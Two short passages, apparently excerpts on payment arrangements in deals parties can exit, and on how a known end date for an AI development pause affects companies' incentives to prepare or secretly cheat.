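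The terms for leaving a deal affect how the payer should pay. If the payer hands over 75 at signing and the holder can lawfully leave after four months, the payment may prevent only about 3 in losses. The payer should instead pay yearly and stop when the holder gives notice. A trustee should hold any deposit until the notice period ends and any required dismantling is complete. The holder needs the same protection if the payer leaves, such as a final payment from the trust account to cover the cost of restarting.

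Finke warns that AI companies sure of a pause's end date would spend its last years preparing to speed up. But a known end date also makes secret cheating less useful near the end, because the other side will restart before the cheater can overtake it. Plan A's pause is due to last five years, so in Gan's example the most dangerous period would fall between the second year and the final months.
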